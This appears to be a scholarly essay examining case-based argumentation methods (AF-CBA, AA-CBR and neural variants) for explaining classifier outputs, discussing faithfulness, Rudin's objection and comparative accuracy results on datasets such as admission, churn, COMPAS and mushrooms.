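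This is the opponent's *Worse* move in the form of a question. A few of the generated questions, however, mentioned things that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. AF-CBA could avoid this risk, because the program has already computed the relevant differences. A simple template could turn them into a question, such as "Do twelve more test points and research experience make up for a grade average that is 0.2 lower?" Templates could also produce questions about counterexamples and cases near the boundary. It would be harder to generate a good question about a feature's direction, since the program has no independent evidence that the directions it was given might be wrong.

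A program can also ask another program the critical questions and assess its replies. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tested nine language models this way on 200 moral dilemmas. None of the nine was among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Two language models judged whether each reply was believable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion, and then assessed the defence as a whole. In 89.6% of cases the two judges agreed on whether the defence had failed, and people settled the rest.

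About 18% of the 6,778 scored defences failed on at least one point. The reply usually gave too little support for the conclusion, often because the model had started to qualify its position. Hardly any defences failed for irrelevance. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of the failures.

The experiment shows that language models can adapt standard critical questions to a particular argument and keep up the exchange on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about arguments from precedent, because the models hardly ever used analogy, one of the thirteen schemes available to them. About 70% of their arguments weighed an action against values.

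The scoring would also need to change before anyone used it on classifier explanations, because it penalizes a model for hedging under questioning. If nobody knows whether twelve test points outweigh two tenths of a grade, a defender of *g* who admits this gives the applicant the most useful answer available.

The experiment also compared the reasoning a model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave the reader afterwards. The two used different argument schemes in at least one in five dilemmas, and on average the models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justification.

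## Whether the explanation describes the classifier

The fifth critical question is whether the classifier relied on the cited precedent, or at least on the features it shares with the new case. AF-CBA can't establish this because it doesn't examine the classifier's internal workings.

Suppose one classifier has learned the rule "admit everyone with a score of at least 310" and another has learned "admit everyone with an average of at least 8.0". Both rules fit the university's decisions on *A* and *C*. Both classifiers admit *f* (318, 8.4, research experience), and AF-CBA gives the same argument for both outputs, that *A* was admitted with 310 and 8.0 and *f* is better on every feature. A reader cannot tell from this argument that one classifier ignores grades and the other ignores test scores.

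The argument for *g* (322, 7.8, research experience) is more misleading. Only the score rule admits *g*. The defender cites *A* and claims that twelve extra points and research experience make up for two tenths of a grade. A reader would conclude that the classifier had weighed points against grades, when it used only the score.

### Justification without description

Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works", because it shows how a different and more interpretable model could justify the output. In their 2023 paper, Peters and colleagues reserve the word "justification" for explanations by methods that have no access to the model. Such a justification presents the assumptions under which someone could defend the output.

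As Prakken and Ratsma point out, users of the method also don't know how the people who decided the training cases reasoned. Prakken and Ratsma borrowed their model of argument from law because it seems close to how people argue about such decisions. They didn't observe a classifier or an admissions officer using it.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a university's classifier rejects *f*, the admission of *A* is a good ground for appeal, however the classifier reached its output. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how the classifier reached it. Suppose a benefits model flags a family for fraud only because one parent has two nationalities. If the case base contains a fraudulent family with fewer irregularities in its file, the program can cite that family and report no relevant differences. Even if that argument were sound, the auditor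 would not learn from it that the parent's nationalities caused the flag.

The auditor would learn more by changing the case and running the classifier again. If *f*'s average drops to 7.5, the score rule still admits *f* but the grade rule doesn't. Prakken and Ratsma assume that the program can observe the classifier's output for a given input, so it could run this test. But their argument game has no move for reporting the result.

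### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should design interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. As Prakken and Ratsma present her argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation system that is separate from the classifier is in effect a second classifier.
2. If the second classifier were as good as the first, the first would be redundant.
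3. So if the first classifier is worth keeping, the second must be worse.
4. A worse system may distract users from the first classifier's correct outputs.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use a model that people can understand directly.

Prakken and Ratsma reject the first premise. AF-CBA takes the classifier's label as given and never proposes another one. The defender can win for any output that has a citable precedent, so AF-CBA can't contradict the classifier.

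This answers the premise as stated, but it also means that AF-CBA can't warn users about mistakes by disagreeing with the classifier, as a second classifier might. AF-CBA had a trivial defence for more than two thirds of the random forest's wrong outputs about applicants. Rudin worries that an explanation will lead people away from correct outputs. Another risk is that an explanation like this one can reassure them when the output is wrong.

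The reply doesn't fully remove Rudin's worry either, because an explanation can lead users to reject correct outputs without proposing a label of its own. Prakken and Ratsma want their explanations to give users grounds for criticising an output, for example when the defence depends on a doubtful claim of compensation. But about 33 applicants had outputs with non-trivial explanations, and about 23 of those outputs were correct. A user who rejected them all would have overruled the correct ones to catch about 10 mistakes.

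Some of Prakken and Ratsma's own results also favour Rudin's alternative. Before choosing which classifiers to explain, they compared six kinds by F1 score, including these three:

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.000 | 0.724 | 0.947 |
| Logistic regression | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.938 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.964 |

They describe decision trees and logistic regression as white boxes, meaning people can read how they work. On the mushroom data, a decision tree did as well as any other classifier. On the churn data, logistic regression beat all five other classifiers, so the churn outputs that AF-CBA explained came from a model whose coefficients anyone could have inspected. An opaque model came first only on the admission data, where it beat the decision tree by just 0.017.

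These are easy datasets, and an opaque model may have a larger advantage on harder ones. Prakken and Ratsma reasonably answer that the only way to find the right approach is to develop and test each one. Rudin's advice is also useful only to people who choose the model. An applicant to a university that has already bought a proprietary classifier can't replace it, and may prefer a justification to a label alone.

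### The classifier's own outputs as precedents

Peters and colleagues' 2023 variant needs no training data, so it can be used when that data is unavailable. The owner of a proprietary model often keeps the training data secret too, and old data may no longer exist. Peters and colleagues, one of whom works for the Netherlands National Police, had also seen cases where staff were allowed to use a classifier but privacy concerns kept them from its training data.

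The variant builds its case base from the classifier's earlier outputs. The classifier labels a new case, the program defends that label by citing cases that the classifier labelled before, and the new case then joins the case base with its predicted label. The method needs only a few earlier cases with each label to start.

Peters and colleagues tried this on the churn data. They trained a classifier on half of the 7,032 customers and fed it the other half one customer at a time. They did this three times with different random halves. The classifier's average accuracy was 0.77, so about 800 of the 3,516 labels in the final case base were wrong.

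They then compared the results with those from a case base of the same customers with their real labels. With the predicted labels, the number of best precedents was much the same, trivial explanations were slightly less common, and there was less conflict. Making the case base consistent would have meant deleting about 240 customers if it used the real labels, but fewer if it used the predicted ones. This makes sense, because a classifier tends to give unusual customers the label that is normal for people like them.

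Peters and colleagues conclude that the variant has no significant adverse effects. However, their measures only count precedents, conflicts and types of explanation. None compares the argument with how the classifier produces its outputs.

The variant comes closer to describing the classifier in one respect, because "*A* was admitted" is now a statement about what the classifier did. Conflicts between precedents also become more informative. If the classifier refused someone who was better than *A* on every feature, then either it sometimes penalises better values or the assumed directions are wrong. An auditor would want to know about such a conflict, whereas the same conflict in the real labels might only show that customers are unpredictable.

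But the argument for *f* would still be the same under the score rule and the grade rule, since both admit *A*. The precedents show the classifier's outputs but not which features it uses.

The variant also weakens the justification, because one of the classifier's mistakes can help to defend the next. Peters and colleagues think it is an advantage that mistakes carry over, because this brings the argument closer to the classifier. But they admit that it is hard to say whether a wrong output is better defended with correct precedents or with the classifier's own, and they insist that users should know which kind they are getting. A rejected applicant would surely care whether it was the university or the program that refused the better candidate cited as a precedent.

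Twin systems are another way to tie the precedents more closely to the model. They pair a neural network with a case-based system that uses the same data. Prakken and Ratsma describe the main idea as extracting feature weights from the network and using them to find the nearest past cases. If a network didn't use grades, their weight would ideally be near zero, and grades wouldn't affect which cases the system showed. The network still wouldn't have looked up those cases to produce its output, but the choice of cases would at least reflect the features it uses.

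### Letting the precedents decide

If the argument game itself chooses the label, there is no separate classifier for the argument to misdescribe. Peters and colleagues tested such a program in 2026. It plays the game for both labels, without empty compensation. If the defender can win for only one label, the program outputs that label. If the defender can win for both or neither, it outputs the label that is more common in the data.

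They used the admission data and up to 7,000 cases each from the churn data, COMPAS and the Global Terrorism Database, whose label records whether an incident was a suicide attack. They compared AF-CBA with a decision tree and a random forest, both on default settings. The table gives the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the two labels, followed by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC measures the correlation between the predicted and real labels, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that always gives the same label. One version of AF-CBA uses the learned preferences with contexts, and the other uses the global ones.

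| F1 / MCC | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, contexts | AF-CBA, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.64 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.51 |
| Churn | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.27 |
| Terrorism | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.20 |
| COMPAS | 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.07 |

These are averages from cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. AF-CBA did best on the admission data, but on a separate test set that Peters and colleagues had held back, the decision tree (MCC 0.59) and the random forest (0.55) did better than the two versions of AF-CBA (0.43 and 0.46). That test set had only 100 applicants, about eight of them refused, so a few refusals could change the ranking. On the terrorism data, AF-CBA was clearly worse in both tests.

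Peters and colleagues also report that AF-CBA was roughly as accurate as the other classifiers on three of the four datasets. This is a weak result, because always choosing the more common label would give an accuracy of 92% for admission, 73% for churn, 95% for terrorism and 66% for COMPAS. AF-CBA was at most about four percentage points more accurate than this baseline on any dataset.

The next table shows how often the game could defend one label or both:

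| | Contexts: one label | Contexts: both | Global: one label | Global: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 86% | 12% | 75% | 25% |
| Churn | 71% | 16% | 19% | 81% |
| Terrorism | 76% | 12% | 75% | 25% |
| COMPAS | 14% | 86% | 3% | 97% |

On COMPAS, both labels had a winning argument in the game for 86% to 97% of people. The program predicted that these people would not reoffend, because most people in the data hadn't. It could still show each of them a winning argument for that label, but it had actually chosen the label because both were defensible and that one was more common.

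Peters and colleagues suggest other ways to choose a default, such as a presumption of innocence or the label whose worst consequences are more acceptable. They also suggest letting a stronger classifier decide the cases that AF-CBA can't, and then using AF-CBA to justify that classifier's outputs. This would probably improve accuracy, but the fifth critical question would apply again to those cases.

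### Cases where only one label is defensible

AF-CBA looks better when the comparison includes only the cases for which it could defend exactly one label. These are the MCC scores for the version with contexts:

| | Test cases per round (approx.) | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 69 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Churn | 795 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Terrorism | 851 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
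| COMPAS | 157 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The global version shows the same pattern. On the churn data it reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the random forest, though only for the 19% of customers whose label it could decide. Peters and colleagues suggest that when AF-CBA finds a winning strategy for only one label, that label is correct more often than the other models' predictions. The exceptions are the terrorism data and the held-back admission data. On the latter, both other models scored 0.64 and AF-CBA scored 0.52.

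The comparison also favours AF-CBA because AF-CBA selected the cases. A random forest consists of many trees that vote on the label, so it too could set aside the cases where the vote is close. To compare them fairly, one could test each method on the 14% of COMPAS cases where its confidence is highest. Still, it is useful for a classifier to identify which of its outputs have one-sided support in the past cases, provided the user sees this information.

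Peters and colleagues also mention a study by Nouwens and others on medical assessments for driving licences, with more than 30,000 cases. Traditional case-based reasoning was the most accurate method, and a hybrid method also beat those that relied purely on precedential constraint.

### Whether the arguments are simpler than decision trees

Peters and colleagues think that a small loss of performance may be acceptable in areas such as law enforcement if the explanations are easier to understand. Since the reader of a decision tree only follows one path, the fairest of their measures is depth, which counts the steps on a path:

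| Average depth | Decision tree | AF-CBA, contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Churn | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| Terrorism | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 14.6 | 2.7 |

AF-CBA's paths are shorter than a decision tree's, but checking a citation means comparing two cases on every feature, while a step in a tree checks only one.

The trees were also larger than they needed to be. By default, the software splits the data until each end point contains only one label, if possible. The COMPAS tree had 1,993 end points for about 5,600 training cases, or fewer than three cases each on average. Someone who wanted a readable tree would limit its depth, and a tree with at most five steps has no more than 32 end points. Peters and colleagues didn't try such trees, so they can't show that AF-CBA offers a better balance of accuracy and simplicity.

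The defender always makes the last move, so an AF-CBA winning strategy of at most three moves has a depth of either 1 (a citation that the opponent can't attack) or 3 (a citation, an objection and a reply). The average depth of 1.22 for admission therefore means that about 89% of the explanations were only a citation. The share was about 80% for churn and 83% for terrorism, but only about 14% for COMPAS, where the opponent usually had an objection.

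These percentages almost exactly match the share of singly justified cases among cases with a winning strategy. In the version with contexts, the game therefore seems to produce a label mainly when past cases force one label and not the other, and the learned preferences seldom determine the result. This eases the concern behind the fifth critical question. The preferences come from the SHAP scores of another opaque classifier, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a black box in the process. If the preferences rarely matter, the citation almost fully explains how the program chose the label.

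### Debates that start from a default label

AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, is an older method in which the debate also determines the label. Čyras, Satoh and Toni introduced it in 2016. It treats each past case as a possible exception to more general ones:

1. The debate starts with a default argument, which has no features and carries a default label.
2. A past case attacks a case with the opposite label if it has all of that case's features and at least one more. It doesn't attack if another case with its own label lies in between.
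3. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks, because such cases are irrelevant to it.
4. If the default argument is in the grounded extension, the program outputs the default label. Otherwise it outputs the other one.

Here is an invented example with mushrooms:

| Case | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Default | none | edible |
| 1 | red cap | poisonous |
| 2 | red cap, smooth stalk | edible |
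| 3 | red cap, smooth stalk, foul odour | poisonous |

Case 1 attacks the default, case 2 attacks case 1, and case 3 attacks case 2. A new mushroom with a red cap, a smooth stalk and no foul odour attacks case 3, which leaves case 2 without an attacker. Case 2 defeats case 1, so the default stands and the program outputs "edible". If the stalk had been rough, the new mushroom would also have attacked case 2. Case 1 would then have defeated the default, and the program would have output "poisonous".

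This debate describes the classifier, since a reader can follow the attacks to the program's label. Deleting case 2 shows that the program relied on it, because nothing then attacks case 1 and the label for the new mushroom changes to "poisonous". When AF-CBA explains another classifier, deleting a precedent from its case base changes the explanation but never that classifier's output.

Because AA-CBR assigns no tendencies to features, it can leave out precedents that AF-CBA would cite. For example, AA-CBR treats an edible mushroom with slimy gills as irrelevant to a new mushroom without them, even if slimy gills count against "edible". Sometimes AA-CBR cites no past case. In Prakken and Ratsma's trade secrets example, if the default is a win for the defendant, AA-CBR's explanation of a win for the plaintiff contains only the new dispute.

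The default label also has a large influence. In *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues applied the method to the mushroom data and chose "edible" as the default because it gave the best results. A mushroom to which no past case is relevant would therefore be classified as edible, although "poisonous" would be a safer default for anyone deciding whether to eat it.

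In Gould and Toni's 2025 test on the same data, plain AA-CBR was right only 48% of the time. Its other scores are what one would expect if it had called every mushroom poisonous. The coding of the data probably explains this. Every mushroom has one cap colour, one odour and so on, so when each possible value becomes a yes-or-no feature, all mushrooms have the same number of features. No mushroom can then have all of another's features plus one more, so a past mushroom is relevant to a new one only if their features match exactly, and AA-CBR almost always returns its default answer.

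Cocarascu and colleagues' solution was to keep only the most informative features. They selected these with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. In Gould and Toni's test, this raised accuracy to 84% with 22 of the 117 features. The debate still shows how the program gets from those 22 features to a label, but not why the program used them.

### Debates built by neural networks

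More recent versions give neural networks a larger role. Gould and Toni's Gradual AA-CBR (2025) learns how strong each argument is and how strongly it attacks or supports the others. Every past case starts with a base score between 0 and 1. An attack has a negative weight, and support from a case with the same label has a positive one. The program repeatedly updates each argument *a*:

strength(*a*) = max(0, base(*a*) + Σ weight(*b*, *a*) · strength(*b*))

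The sum runs over all arguments *b* that attack or support *a*. For example, if an argument has a base score of 0.5, a supporter with strength 0.8 and weight 0.5 adds 0.4, and an attacker with strength 1 and weight −0.6 subtracts 0.6, which leaves 0.3. Each class has its own target argument, and the program outputs the class whose target ends up strongest. This removes the need for a default label and allows more than two classes.

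Gradual AA-CBR reached 98% accuracy on mushrooms, compared with 99% for a simple neural network. Its accuracy was also close to the network's in grading brain tumours (86% against 85%), detecting breast cancer (95% against 98%) and identifying iris species (97% for both). Plain AA-CBR scored 67% on the brain tumours. However, these are the best results Gould and Toni observed, and training often failed, depending on the random starting weights. Training succeeded in 79% of attempts on the iris data, but in only 16% on breast cancer and 11% on brain tumours.

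The attacks are also harder to interpret in Gradual AA-CBR. In plain AA-CBR, one case attacks another because it has extra features, which anyone can verify. Gradual AA-CBR adds up each case's features using learned weights and treats the case with the higher total as more exceptional. A reader can inspect the weights but may not see why a higher total should make one mushroom an exception to another.

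*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original kind of attack and uses it to classify images. A neural network first splits an image into objects and lists their properties, such as "large cube" or "small metal sphere". AA-CBR then determines the label by argumentation over those lists.

The argumentation method was tested on CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial images with misleading clues. In the training images of one class, for example, all large cubes are grey, although the colour is irrelevant to the class and varies in the test images. With three classes, the method classified 75.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 48.7% for a standard image network and 82.4% for the best rival, a neurosymbolic model without argumentation. On images with the same misleading clues as the training set, the rival had scored 98.9%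 and the argumentation method 75.6%, so the argumentation method's accuracy hardly dropped on the test images. In a harder version with six classes, it scored 62.9% and the best rival 91.3%.

Here the debate covers only the second half of the process. If the network misclassifies a cylinder as a cube, the debate will still proceed as if the object were a cube. The cited cases may not be real images, because de Olim Gaul and colleagues clustered the training data and used the cluster centres as cases.

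Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, let deep neural networks compute both the base scores and the weights of the attacks and supports. Their case base consists of the real training examples nearest to the cluster centres. They compared the method with the same kind of network without the debate and, for tables of data, with a decision tree limited to ten steps. These are average F1 scores over five runs, in per cent:

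| | Deep Arguing | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess (endgames) | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype (forests) | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
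| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

Adding the debate barely reduced accuracy, except on chess. Gradual AA-CBR ran out of time on five of the six tables and scored only 34% on brain tumours, far below the 86% reported in its own paper. A program would score about 34% by giving every tumour the same grade, so training probably failed in the way the earlier paper describes.

Gould and Toni call the explanations from Deep Arguing "faithful". An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. They have good reason for the claim, because the strengths of the arguments in the graph determine the output. AF-CBA's explanations of another classifier's outputs could be faithful in this sense only by luck.

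But the graph doesn't explain its weights. In one example, the program classifies a photo as a ship rather than a truck. The graph shows that the program dismissed all but one of the trucks in the case base as irrelevant. It dismissed only one of the ships, which was photographed from above. A reader might guess that the network uses the camera angle, but can't confirm this from the graph because the weights come from unnamed numerical features.

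The printed graph is also incomplete. It shows two of the ten classes and leaves out all attacks and supports with a weight of 0.25 or less, to keep it readable. Many weak attacks could add up to a strong one, so even a reader who trusts the full graph can't be sure that the printed part accounts for the label. Deleting the omitted links and running the debate again would show whether the photo is still labelled a ship without them.
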